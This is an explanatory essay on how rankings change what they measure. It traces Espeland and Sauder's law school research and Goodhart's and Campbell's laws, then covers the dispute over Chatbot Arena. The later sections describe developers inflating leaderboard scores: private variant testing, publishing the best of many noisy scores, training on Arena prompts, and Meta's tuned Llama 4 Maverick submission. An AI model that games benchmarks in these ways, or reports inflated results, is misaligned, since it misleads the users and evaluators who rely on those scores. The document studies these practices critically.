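# Reactivity of Measures: From Law School Rankings to AI Benchmarks and Leaderboards

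## What it means for a measure to change what it measures

Reactivity is the tendency of people and organisations to change their behaviour because someone is measuring them. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder brought the term to the study of rankings in a 2007 article, "Rankings and Reactivity", and a 2016 book, *Engines of Anxiety*. They studied the *US News and World Report* rankings of US law schools and claimed that the rankings had changed the schools, including what deans spend money on and what people mean by a good law school. If so, the rankings partly reflect their own effects on the schools.

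The idea carries over easily to AI, perhaps too easily. AI developers also see their products on public lists that customers, investors and recruits read. AI researchers who write about the problem tend to start from Goodhart's law, the claim that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) remarks that growing evidence from machine learning has strengthened belief in that law. The parallel with law schools is an analogy, and it applies primarily to developers because they, like deans, can read the list and decide how to respond.

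A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models (trained systems such as those behind chatbots). A leaderboard is a public list that ranks models by score. The state of the art is the best published score on a benchmark at a given time. A developer who announces a new state of the art is therefore claiming first place on one benchmark, and the model may not be the most useful one.

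### Sources of the idea

The word "reactive" comes from methodology. In a 1957 article on the validity of experiments, the psychologist Donald Campbell called a measure reactive if it changes what the researcher wants to measure. For example, a questionnaire about prejudice, handed out before a film against prejudice, may set people thinking, so the researcher cannot tell the effect of the film from the effect of the questionnaire. Campbell considered this a defect that a careful experimenter should design around. An article in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes increasingly strong evidence that answering questions can alter people's thoughts, feelings and behaviour.

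For Michelson (2023), in *Reflexive Measurement*, an effect of this kind has to pass through people's awareness. In Michelson's example, a researcher counting cars at a traffic light keeps stepping on the cable that powers it. This changes the traffic, but it doesn't qualify because the drivers don't know that anyone is studying them. Michelson also distinguishes measurement that alters the phenomenon from measurement that alters only the data. For example, people who lie to a pollster distort the data, but their opinions stay the same.

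The sociologist Robert Merton coined "self-fulfilling prophecy" in a 1948 essay. In his parable, the Last National Bank is sound until its depositors believe it is about to fail; they rush to withdraw their money, and it fails. Michael Biggs's handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) quotes Merton's definition, in which "a false definition of the situation" leads to behaviour that makes it true. Espeland and Sauder use the phrase more loosely, for a process in which reactions to a measure confirm what it predicted or make it more valid, whether or not anything was false at the start. For example, two schools' scores may differ only by noise, but if enough applicants act on the difference, the schools will really differ in a few years.

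Commensuration, the other half of their account, means turning different qualities into quantities on one shared scale, as prices and school grades do. Espeland and Mitchell Stevens made it a subject for sociologists in a 1998 article, "Commensuration as a Social Process". The conversion discards most of the information about each thing, which is also why it is useful, since few applicants could compare two hundred schools by reading about each. But someone has to decide what goes into the number and how to weight it, and most readers never examine those choices. In *Islands of Qualities in an Ocean of Quantification*, a published conversation (Ossandón, Espeland and Sauder, 2021), Sauder recalls that Espeland came to rankings from commensuration, while he came from the study of status hierarchies.

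Economists reached a related idea through monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply, and each chose the measure of money that had so far shown the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Charles Goodhart acknowledges in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the oil shock and the property bust would have disturbed them anyway, but he was struck that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. This led him to remark at a conference in Sydney that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line", based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

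The best-known version of Goodhart's law is later and broader: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote this sentence in 1997, in an essay on the auditing of British universities, though many writers, including Michelson, credit it to Goodhart. Majka and El-Mhamdi trace the reformulation behind it to Keith Hoskin a year earlier. The new wording shifted the subject from a correlation between two economic quantities to whether a measure is any good. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) notes how far readers have stretched the original and identifies several distinct kinds of failure under the one name.

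Campbell, meanwhile, had grown more pessimistic. In a 1970s paper on evaluating social programmes, reprinted as Campbell (2011), he proposed what is now called Campbell's law: the more a social indicator is used for decisions, the more it is corrupted and the more it distorts the process it monitors. He treated these as two laws, one for the indicator and one for the process, and admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, though the anecdotes are good. In Chicago, people distrusted the vote count, which officials guarded with elaborate precautions, and trusted the census, which had few. Campbell thought they were right, because jobs and money depended on the votes, while politicians had hardly used the census. In Texarkana, private contractors taught disadvantaged children for a fee that depended on gains in test scores. The contractors taught the answers to items on the final test,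 and defended this by arguing that a higher score on that test was the agreed goal.

### Two mechanisms and three effects

One of the two mechanisms by which measures affect behaviour in Espeland and Sauder's 2007 framework is the self-fulfilling prophecy, which works through expectations. Outsiders see a high score, expect a better organisation, and send it applications, money or praise, so it has more resources the next time it is measured. People who rate reputations may rely on last year's rank. People inside the organisation learn what the measure counts and change their work to fit.

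Commensuration changes what people pay attention to. When one number stands for many things, people watch the number. They notice differences that were once too small to notice, and lose sight of whatever the number leaves out. A ranking also makes each organisation's position depend on all the others. In the conversation with Ossandón, Espeland describes the "zero-sum quality" of this relationship, in which a school can do well and still fall because a rival has done something else, possibly something the school considers improper.

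The framework then lists three effects: organisations reallocate resources, people redefine their work, and they game the numbers. Gaming means raising a score without improving the quality it is meant to measure. Cases that Campbell collected decades earlier illustrate all three. When an employment office rated its staff by how many people they placed in jobs, the staff concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected the people who most needed help. When the office counted cases handled, staff came to treat an interview as something to get through quickly. Police departments under pressure to solve a high proportion of crimes could postpone recording a complaint until they had solved the crime.

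One of Campbell's police cases is harder to assign to a single effect. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries. These confessions improved the department's figures, but the sociologist Jerome Skolnick, who studied the practice, believed that many of them were false. The police were gaming a number, but they were also changing how courts sentenced burglars. The three effects will probably overlap in other cases too.

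Espeland and Sauder call the framework an orienting heuristic, not a general theory. It shows researchers where a measure may be having effects but doesn't specify how large they will be. Fourteen years later, Sauder still preferred to call its parts concepts and resisted the word "model". Espeland criticized the framework for understating how much numbers help produce what they measure.

### How reactivity differs from Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

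Majka and El-Mhamdi show mathematically that putting a measure under pressure does not always make it worse, contrary to Goodhart's law as Strathern words it. They also show the unstated assumptions behind the usual argument. Their model treats a metric as the sum of the goal and a discrepancy, and represents optimisation by considering only cases where the metric exceeds a threshold, then raising that threshold without limit.

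The effect on the goal depends on how the goal and the discrepancy vary. If both follow a normal distribution and the goal varies more, selecting cases with a metric above a high threshold still selects for a high goal. With a variance of 4 for the goal, 1 for the discrepancy and no correlation between them, raising the threshold by one point raises the average goal of the selected cases by about four fifths of a point. Among those cases, however, the correlation between metric and goal shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this outcome benign. In the weak case, the goal stays short of its maximum however high the metric goes. The strong case is the alarming one. In their example, pushing the metric up drives the goal down to its minimum, because extreme discrepancies are fairly common and tend to occur where the goal is small.

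Selection alone causes the damage in this model. Nobody reacts to anything, and the goal keeps the same meaning throughout. Espeland and Sauder are interested in what the model holds fixed, namely what the organisations do and what everyone takes quality to be.

Campbell's law comes closer to describing reactivity, because it covers changes to the process being measured as well as to the indicator. But calling a process corrupted assumes that people know what it was for. Campbell could say without argument that Soviet nail factories had gone wrong when they made only the largest nails to meet targets set by weight. People disagree much more about what makes a law school good. Where there is no settled answer, a measure can provide one, and organisations may then conform to it because they believe in it.

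An invented example shows the difference. An agency ranks language schools by a written test, scored out of 100. Call a school's score S, and split it into quality Q and a test-specific gain G, the part of the score that does not reflect quality:

S = Q + G

At first, everyone agrees that a good school teaches people to write and speak, so Q is the average of the two abilities. Two schools, Alder and Birch, start with the same student abilities, 60 in writing and 40 in speaking, so Q is 50 for both. The test covers only writing, so S is 60 and G is 10.

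Alder drills its students in the test's format, which raises their score to 75 but leaves their abilities unchanged. Birch replaces its conversation classes with writing classes, and its students end up writing at 75 and speaking at 25.

| Invented figures | Writing | Speaking | S | Q as both skills | G on that view | Q as writing only | G on that view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both schools before | 60 | 40 | 60 | 50 | 10 | 60 | 0 |
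| Alder afterwards | 60 | 40 | 75 | 50 | 25 | 60 | 15 |
| Birch afterwards | 75 | 25 | 75 | 50 | 25 | 75 | 0 |

The two schools are equal by the original standard, each with a Q of 50 and a G of 25. They differ on a held-out writing test with fresh items that neither could have prepared for, where Alder's students fall back to 60 and Birch's stay at 75. Suppose that applicants, employers and the teachers themselves get used to the ranking and begin to use "a good school" to mean one that teaches writing. Birch's Q is then 75 and its G is zero. The score used to overstate quality by 10 points and now matches it exactly, even though Birch's students speak worse than before.

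A defender of Goodhart's law can call Birch another instance of it, because by the old standard Birch's score is as inflated as Alder's. That is correct as long as someone still uses the old standard. Once everyone has abandoned it, there is no longer a gap between Birch's score and the standard people use to judge it.

The measure can even become more accurate while the old standard stays the same. Suppose several schools used to excel at conversation, and the written test ranked them too low. If they all copy Birch, and speaking settles at 25 at every school, the schools differ only in writing. The test then ranks them correctly even for an applicant who cares about both skills, but that applicant can no longer find a school that teaches conversation well.

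Reactivity may make a measure more or less accurate, and a weakness of the framework is that researchers cannot use it alone to predict which. Because reactivity can improve accuracy, improved validity does not show that a measure has done no harm. This is easy to forget when scores are usually checked against other judgements of quality, which may also have changed.

Espeland and Sauder trace much of the difficulty to a tension between using a measure as a neutral description and using it as an incentive. Someone who wants a description needs organisations to act as if they were not being measured, and will treat any reaction as contamination, as Campbell did in 1957. But anyone who publishes scores to improve organisations is relying on that reaction. The same number often has to serve both purposes. Campbell saw this problem in schools. He thought that achievement tests could be valuable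 indicators where teachers aimed at general competence, but that the tests lost this value and damaged the teaching once the scores became the goal.

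## How the US News rankings changed law schools

Espeland and Sauder's 2007 article rests mainly on 136 open-ended interviews, conducted in two waves (66, then 70) with people from 70 of the roughly 190 accredited law schools. They also visited seven schools. In an interview, a dean can explain why the scholarship budget changed and who asked for it, but may also find it convenient to blame a magazine for an unpopular choice. Interviews also can't establish how large the effects were across all schools. There was no obvious comparison group either. As the law professor Victoria VanZandt notes in *Review of Engines of anxiety* (2017), US News ranked every law school, whereas in other fields it ranked only the top tier.

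The formula at the time gave 40% of the weight to reputation, 25% to selectivity, 20% to graduates' success in finding work and 15% to faculty resources, which included spending per student and the number of books in the library. Selectivity depended largely on entering students' median score on the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). US News measured reputation through surveys. According to its *USNWR Law Methodology* (2008), it asked deans, academic deans, heads of appointments committees and the most recently tenured professors to rate programmes from 1 to 5, with a "don't know" option. The average of these ratings made up 25% of a school's total score.

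### Four ways a rank can come true

Espeland and Sauder found four ways a rank could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. The most direct is through applicants. Two elite schools in their study admitted many of the same people, most of whom preferred the higher-ranked school, and this preference reversed when the schools swapped places. The schools had probably not changed much in the meantime, but the one that moved ahead then got more of the students both wanted, and those students' test scores counted in the next ranking. Employers strengthen the effect. One told Espeland and Sauder that a school's reputation was a better sign of intelligence than a student's grades, and VanZandt reports that top law firms mainly screened applicants by the rank of their school.

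Whether the rankings also influenced the reputation surveys is more disputed. Hardly anyone knows 184 law schools well enough to rate them, so a respondent may fall back on last year's list. Jeffrey Stake, a law professor, argued in 2006 that past ranks did influence later reputation scores. Richard Schmalbeck had argued earlier that law schools' reputations were durable and that the rankings had done little to change them. But reputations would hold steady both if respondents ignored the rankings and if they relied on a ranking that was itself based largely on earlier reputation scores.

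Recent figures are more informative because overall rank and reputation now differ more. In a list on TaxProf Blog (2026), a site about legal education, Harvard is joint second for reputation among academics but sixth overall, Berkeley is joint fifth but sixteenth, and Georgetown is joint eleventh but eighteenth. Academics clearly aren't copying the current list, at least for famous schools, which favours Schmalbeck's view. Rank could still strongly influence the reputation of obscure schools, about which respondents know little else. Its influence could also be slow, since the academics who rate Berkeley highly today spent decades reading the older rankings.

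Rankings also affected law schools' funding. University leaders used ranks when dividing up budgets, and deans used them to argue for more money. Because the ranking formula included spending per student, a school that won money for rising could expect to rise further. Donors may also give more to schools that rise. Texas A&M's law school went from 46th to 22nd in four years while expanding its campus and attracting donors and prominent faculty, as Deese (2026) reports in *Texas A&M Law's rise turns Fort Worth into unlikely legal education boomtown*. It is hard to tell from outside whether the higher rank brought in money or the money raised the rank, but probably both happened.

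Finally, schools changed to fit the criteria, which favored well-funded research institutions with high-scoring students. A school whose mission was to train local lawyers, or to give a chance to people with poor test scores, ranked lower for doing so. If it gave up that mission, the ranking became a more accurate description of it, as happened with Birch, the hypothetical language school.

### Scholarships, careers offices and test scores

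Schools shifted resources most clearly in financial aid, moving money from need-based to merit-based scholarships, which in practice often meant scholarships based on LSAT scores. An applicant one point above a school's median LSAT score raises that median as much as an applicant ten points above it. A school could therefore raise its median by offering scholarships to a moderate number of applicants with slightly higher scores. This left less aid for poorer students with ordinary scores.

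The rankings redefined the job of career services staff. Espeland and Sauder found in *Engines of Anxiety* that schools shifted staff time from counselling and building contacts with employers to tracking graduates' employment. Many of these staff had been unhappy lawyers and had taken the job to help others find satisfying work. Now they spent much of their time chasing graduates to ask whether they had jobs, because the ranking formula counted the employment rate. They were also convenient to blame when a school's rank fell. One had lost her job the day before she spoke to the researchers, after her school fell two places.

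Some schools hid low scores in part-time programmes. At the time, US News counted only full-time students in the median, so a school could admit a weaker applicant part-time and report a stronger class without changing whom it admitted. In 2009 the magazine began counting part-time students as well. Other methods VanZandt lists include encouraging applications in order to reject them, which makes a school look more selective, and taking transfer students, who pay tuition but don't appear in the figures for the entering class.

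Schools could also misreport their data. In one year, 29 of 177 law schools gave US News a higher median LSAT score than they gave the American Bar Association (ABA), which accredits them. A year later, 13 did. Some of the differences may have been honest mistakes, but random mistakes would have gone in both directions. The ABA could also punish schools in ways that US News couldn't.

All of these practices count as gaming, but they do different kinds of damage. Reporting a false median misleads readers but doesn't change the school itself. Moving students into a part-time programme affects their timetables and possibly their finances. An administrator quoted in the book said that what was best for the student was not always what was best "for the numbers".

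### Why schools could not shield their core work

Organisations often formally comply with an outside demand but carry on as before, which sociologists call decoupling. A law school might have appointed one person to deal with US News and let everyone else get on with teaching and admissions. In their 2009 article "The Discipline of Rankings", Sauder and Espeland asked why decoupling had mostly failed in law schools. They drew on the philosopher Michel Foucault's account of discipline, in which people who know they may be watched begin to supervise themselves.

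The rankings acted as surveillance because they were public, came out every year, and compared each school with all the others on the same criteria. Even a small departure from the norm was visible to applicants, alumni and university presidents. The numbers also came directly from the school's central activities, including admissions, so an admissions office could not shield its decisions from the rankings. Staff came to anticipate how each choice would affect the rank without being told to.

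Anxiety drove much of the change. In *rating the rankings* (2009), a short article for general readers, Espeland and Sauder describe reactions ranging from champagne and bonuses to emergency meetings and fear of dismissal when a new list came out. But the list also appealed to people, even those who thought it was nonsense. A dean who despised the method could still enjoy a rise and announce it to alumni. Professors were poorly placed to object to ranking itself, since they graded students on a curve and hired new colleagues almost entirely from top-tier schools.

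*Engines of Anxiety* extended the research to more than 200 interviews, now including students as well as administrators and faculty, along with observation, documents, school statistics and online material. It traces the effects of the rankings from admission to first job, and finds that they affected applicants more deeply than the 2007 article suggested. Many applicants saw a school's rank as a judgment of their own ability, and rejection from a first-tier school as a personal failure.

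Some deans defended the rankings, saying that the list gave applicants information that schools had been slow to provide and made complacent schools pay attention to how their graduates were doing. The legal news site Above the Law (2025) makes a similar case for the old ranking, arguing that it "democratized insider knowledge". Applicants with lawyers in the family already knew roughly which schools counted, and the ranking let everyone else find out. This is a real benefit, but Espeland and Sauder's interviews can't show whether it outweighs the costs.

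VanZandt admired the book but found a large gap in it. Espeland and Sauder hardly discuss whether the rankings affected what students learned, even though teaching them is a law school's main purpose. Without knowing this, it is hard to say whether a school that reallocated its budget became worse or only different. She also criticised the sample, because only 33 interviewees were faculty members and the researchers interviewed people at first-tier schools twice as often as people at fourth-tier schools, where reactions may have been different.

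Another criticism is that the account may not fully apply to organisations that face several rankings. Neil Pollock and colleagues argued in 2018, from a study of technology companies, that such organisations not only conform to rankings but also choose which ones to care about and try to influence the people who produce them. Law schools had little room to do this because one ranking dominated, but AI developers choose which benchmarks to report.

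### The data scandals and the withdrawals

In two scandals in 2011, law schools had sent false figures to their accreditor, the ABA, so Espeland and Sauder's method of comparing its medians with those in US News would not have exposed them. Villanova University's law school disclosed that it had inflated the test scores and grades of its entering students for several years. Later that year, an investigation commissioned by the University of Illinois found inflated figures for six of its law school's entering classes and held the admissions dean responsible. The ABA censured both schools and fined Illinois $250,000.

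Espeland and Sauder suggested three remedies in their book. Rankers could use categories that recognised different strengths, several competing rankings could replace the dominant one, or law schools could refuse to submit data, as dental schools had done. VanZandt thought refusal was not a real choice, because US News estimated the figures of any school that refused, the school would probably fall in the rankings, and no school was willing to risk that.

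In November 2022, Yale withdrew from the rankings while ranked first. Its dean, Heather Gerken, objected that the formula discouraged schools from supporting public-interest careers, giving aid according to need and admitting working-class students. Espeland and Sauder had documented much the same effects fifteen years earlier. Harvard withdrew on the same day. The University of Pennsylvania, which also stopped submitting data, complained of an "unnecessarily secretive" method, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian (2026). More than 60 schools eventually joined, according to Bloomberg Law's *Stanford Law Knocks Yale Off #1 Ranking for the First Time* (2026), and US News responded by changing its formula to rely mostly on data that schools must give the ABA, so that it no longer needed their cooperation.

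*The Silly U.S. News Law School Rankings* (Tobin, 2024) lists the new weights. The table shows them beside the old ones. Its last figure is the weight left over after the others are subtracted from the total.

| Part of the formula | In the 2007 study | In 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation surveys | 40% | 25% |
| Entering students' scores and grades, and acceptance rate | 25% | 10% |
| Employment and bar exam results | 20% | 58% |
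| Faculty and other resources | 15% | 7% |

According to TaxProf Blog (2022), the LSAT alone still counted for 11.25% of a school's ranking score shortly before the withdrawals. Its weight then fell to 5%, while the weight of employment ten months after graduation rose from 14% to 33%. Passing the bar exam, which most graduates need to do to practise law, now counts for 25%.

US News also gave way to criticism of how it counted jobs that schools pay for. An earlier edition had reduced the credit for these jobs because some schools were hiring their own graduates. ABA Journal's *Yale remains No. 1 in US News law school rankings* names the College of William & Mary as one school hurt by the change. Yale complained in 2022 that the same rule penalised fellowships for graduates starting out in public-interest work. According to TaxProf Blog (2026), a full-time, long-term fellowship paid for by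 the school now earns full credit if it requires a law degree or bar passage, and so does further study. Because the figures don't distinguish fellowships that launch careers from those that keep unemployed graduates out of the statistics, the earlier rule penalised useful fellowships, while the new one can also reward schools for hiding unemployment.

### Whether leaving reduced reactivity

Leaving the rankings has probably changed what law schools react to more than how much they react. Testing this would require evidence on how scholarship budgets, admissions and staff time changed after 2022, but most of the available evidence is about ranks, opinions and incentives.

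US News kept ranking the schools that stopped submitting data. Pennsylvania ranked fourth in 2026, its fourth year without submitting any. *Stanford tops latest US News law school rankings* (ABA Journal, 2026) reports that 157 of 198 accredited schools responded for the latest edition. The 41 that didn't are fewer than the 60 or more that had joined the boycott, so a fair number seem to have resumed submitting data.

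Schools now find it harder to game the rankings by misreporting data, because US News takes some figures from the ABA. To inflate one of those figures, a school would have to deceive the ABA, which accredits it, and schools have known since 2011 that this can lead to penalties.

The effect of the new weights on admissions is unclear. With the LSAT at 5%, a school has less direct reason to use scholarships to attract high scorers. But Tobin, a law professor at Maryland, argues that bar exam success depends far more on students' credentials at entry than on what the school teaches them. If so, a school that wants good bar results still has a reason to admit high scorers, who now help its ranking through both their LSAT scores and their bar results. The alternative is to spend on bar preparation. Tobin considers basic income tax one of the most important courses in law school, but it isn't on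 the bar exam, so a school guided by the formula would have little reason to encourage students to take it.

Very small differences also matter a great deal under the employment measure. Derek Muller, a law professor at Notre Dame, writes in an analysis excerpted by TaxProf Blog (2026) that "[a] job is a job" under the new rules. A Supreme Court clerkship counts for no more than any other long-term, full-time job that uses the degree. In 2026 Yale lost first place for the first time since the annual rankings began in 1990. Of Stanford's 199 graduates in the class of 2024, 98.4% had qualifying jobs or were in further study, compared with 96.2% of Yale's 215. About three Stanford graduates and eight Yale graduates had neither. Stanford also benefited from its bar results, because US News gives extra credit for passing in a state where more people fail.

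Schools further down the rankings move more. Miami and Louisville each rose 22 places in 2026, and Cleveland State fell 15. Readers might learn to ignore such large swings. In surveys of admissions officers by the test-preparation company Kaplan, the share who said the rankings had lost some of their prestige was 51% in 2023, 62% in 2025 and 58% in 2026. But people can think a ranking has lost prestige and still work hard to rise in it, as the deans in the 2007 study showed. The legal columnist David Lat, interviewed for Bloomberg Law's *Say Goodbye to the Era of Never Changing Law School Rankings* (2026), said that even a fall of one place can affect a school's brand.

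Critics of the new formula cite the order it produces as evidence that it has failed. A column excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *Law School Boycotts Made the U.S. News Rankings a Joke* (2025) argues that the boycott and the changes that followed spoiled a list that used to serve a purpose. Above the Law scorned a projection that had Yale and Harvard tied with Duke for fifth. Muller, who is less critical, told Bloomberg Law that individual positions are debatable but that the broad tiers match both employment outcomes and "common perception".

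Employment outcomes are at least partly independent evidence, although employers read the rankings too. Common perception is a much weaker check, because US News spent more than three decades telling people which law schools were best. Whether the old order was accurate or people simply learned it from the magazine, a new list that departs from it will look wrong to them.

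## Chatbot Arena and the dispute over private testing

Chatbot Arena ranks AI models by popular vote. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched it in 2023, and it has become the best-known public leaderboard in AI. It later became LMArena and is now called Arena. A visitor types a request, two models answer side by side, and the visitor votes for the better answer or calls a tie. The site names the models only after the vote.

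Singh, Nan and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Arena's practices let a few large companies inflate their scores. Arena rejected most of the charges. Arena has much in common with the US News law school rankings, though neither side mentions them.

### One list, close scores and paying customers

Like US News, Arena has little competition. Yupp, the only other start-up that ranked models by public vote, closed in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite their Arena ranks when they launch models. The scores are also close together. In one test in 2025, four models were within 17 points of each other, so a small change in score could move a model several places.

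Arena also sells a service to the companies it ranks. Since September 2025 it has charged developers and other businesses for detailed analyses of how users respond to their models. Its annualised revenue from this service had reached $100 million by June 2026, though its chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, acknowledged that customers pay by usage and have not committed to regular payments. In a January press release, Arena named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies that use its evaluations to improve their models. In October investors valued Arena at $3.1 billion. In its funding announcement, Arena argued that the world needs a neutral third party to test AI (quoted in IT之家, *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元*, 2026).

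A third party that sells services to the companies it ranks has a conflict of interest. But Singh and colleagues collected their data before Chatbot Arena's paid service existed, so that conflict can't explain what they found.

### How votes become scores

Some models face stronger opponents than others, so Arena doesn't simply rank them by the share of contests they win. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, a method from 1952 for estimating the strength of players from head-to-head results. Each AI model i has a strength βᵢ, and the probability that a voter prefers model i to model j depends only on the difference between their strengths:

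P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(βⱼ − βᵢ))

Arena calculates the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, then rescales them to resemble chess ratings. On the usual chess scale, a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests, and one rated 17 points above should win about 52%. Arena publishes a confidence interval with each score and uses these intervals when assigning ranks, because two models whose intervals overlap may be equally good.

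The method can compare models that were never matched directly, as long as they are linked through other opponents. But it assumes that the votes are a fair sample of how each model performs and that the contest stays the same. Singh and colleagues argue that Arena violated both assumptions.

### Private variants and unequal access

Singh and colleagues drew on about 2 million battles, as Arena calls its contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, so they had an interest in the outcome. But they also had unusual access, because Cohere could submit its own models and see what happened to them.

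A private variant is an unreleased version of a model that a developer tests on a leaderboard under an anonymous label. To find out which developers were using them, Singh and colleagues collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models to identify themselves. Arena discards votes from battles in which a model reveals its identity, so these questions did not affect the ranking. The researchers found 27 private variants from Meta on the main leaderboard in the run-up to its Llama 4 models, 10 from Google, 7 from Amazon and none from academic laboratories.

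A model's answer about who made it is not always reliable. Some of Arena's own experimental systems identified themselves as ChatGPT, and Singh and colleagues had to reassign them. The dates also matter, since a company about to launch a model will probably have more versions to test than usual. But dozens of variants gave Llama or Meta as their name or maker, so the finding that Meta tested many at once seems sound.

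It is less clear whether this was unfair. Arena replied that any provider could test as many variants as capacity allowed, that large companies submit more because they develop more, and that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues say that Cohere's private variants on the main leaderboard were part of their own experiments, and that Cohere had never submitted any before. Arena also promised in its reply that a future policy would "explicitly state" that all providers may test multiple variants. This suggests that such testing was open to every provider, but that a provider might not have learned this from the published policy.

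Private testing also gives developers data, because a company that runs its own model receives every prompt that users send to that model. When Cohere went from one private variant to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had received a combined 29.7%. Arena says it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give users a better experience.

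The two sides also disagreed about how much of Arena's traffic goes to open models, mostly because they defined "open" differently. Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% because it left out open-weight models such as Llama, and gave 40.9% instead. In slides for the 2025 NeurIPS conference, Singh and colleagues put the share going to proprietary providers at 61.4%, which leaves 38.6% for everyone else, close to Arena's figure.

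### Models that disappeared

Arena officially listed 47 models as retired. Singh and colleagues found another 205 that it had silently retired by cutting how often users saw them to almost zero. Retirement was more common among open-weight models (87.8%) than proprietary ones (80%). The difference is modest, however, and Arena can't keep a model whose provider has switched it off.

Retiring models can distort the scores because users' prompts change over time. The share of prompts in English fell from over 80% in April 2023 to nearly 50% by January 2025. A model retired early keeps a score based on the old mix of prompts, and its old results also affect its opponents' scores. In an example from Singh and colleagues, Tom beats Susan at chess, and Susan beats Ronald at both chess and tennis. We can guess how Tom would do against Ronald at chess but not at tennis.

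"The Leaderboard Illusion" also simulated rankings of four models while the mixture of tasks changed. Removing one model halfway through produced a different ranking from keeping all four. This shows that retiring models can distort rankings, but the example was built with large differences between tasks, so it doesn't show how many real ranks were wrong. In its reply, Arena did not dispute the count of 205 silently retired models, and promised to mark retired models clearly.

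### The best of many noisy scores

If a developer submits the same model several times under different labels, the scores will differ slightly because different users judge each copy against different opponents. If the developer then publishes only the highest score, that score will probably be too high, even though each test was fair.

The size of this bias depends on the number of tests and on the standard error, which measures how far a score typically strays by chance. The highest of several draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 0.56 standard errors above the mean for 2 draws, 1.54 for 10, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. On the chess scale, a score based on votes between evenly matched models has a standard error of about 11 points with 1,000 votes and about 6 with 3,000. The figures in the table assume that there are no ties and that the opponents' scores are known exactly.

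| Identical variants tested | Expected gain with 1,000 votes each | Expected gain with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real leaderboard by submitting two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena that they were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between. Arena correctly objected that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the test was no evidence of a difference in performance. If the intervals are the usual 95% ones, each score had a standard error of about 11 points, and chance alone would produce a gap of at least 17 points more than a quarter of the time. But Singh and colleagues already knew that the copies did not differ in performance. They objected that a provider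 could see both scores and publish only the higher one.

Arena estimates the bias at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The simple calculation above gives 14, so the two sides disagree less about the statistics than their language suggests. Arena also correctly notes that the bias shrinks as new votes arrive. If a variant chosen from 27 has 1,000 test votes and then receives 2,000 more, its expected advantage falls from 22 points to about 7, assuming that the old votes still count. However, developers most want a high rank on launch day, when few or no new votes have come in.

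The much larger gains that Singh and colleagues simulated deserve little weight. In one place, a preprint of the paper gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, but elsewhere it gives about 50 points from testing 20. Testing more variants can't produce a smaller gain if the spread between them stays the same. Arena pointed out that the simulated gain depends on a spread the researchers chose. Neither the abstract nor the slides for the conference version gives a number for this gain.

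Real differences between variants do not fade. Singh and colleagues also submitted two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B, each slightly better on some internal tests. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models between them. Noise would rarely produce a gap that large, so voters probably did prefer one version. Arena sees this as a benefit of private testing, because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That defence works if the model that wins the most votes is also the best for the people who will use it.

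### Training on Arena's questions

Some Arena prompts recur, so a developer with earlier prompts has some idea of later ones. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025. Arena's prompts still change constantly, which should make Arena harder to prepare for than a fixed benchmark, whose questions may leak into training data.

To see how much this could help, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small Cohere model, with Arena data making up 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples. They compared each version with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from Arena. The version without Arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons, the second won 42.7% and the third won 49.9%, a relative gain of 112% from the first to the third. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the scores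 were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the Arena data did not improve them.

Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test in which an AI model, rather than human voters, judges the answers. Singh and colleagues chose it because its results have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's rankings. But that correlation comes from models built in various ways, and it may not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena data. This possibility, another example of Goodhart's law, supports Arena's objection. The experiment shows that training on Arena data greatly improves results on Arena-like prompts, but it doesn't show how many places a model would gain in Arena's rankings, which depend on human votes.

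It also can't show whether the gain came from gaming, since training on real users' questions might make a model better at answering real users. MMLU doesn't settle this, because a model can get better at conversation without learning more facts. A better check would be to have human judges evaluate the model's answers to new requests from people who don't use Arena.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 and advertised an Arena score that put it second. That score came from an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation. The version that people could download came 32nd when Arena tested it. Arena changed its rules and said that Meta should have been clearer about what it had submitted.

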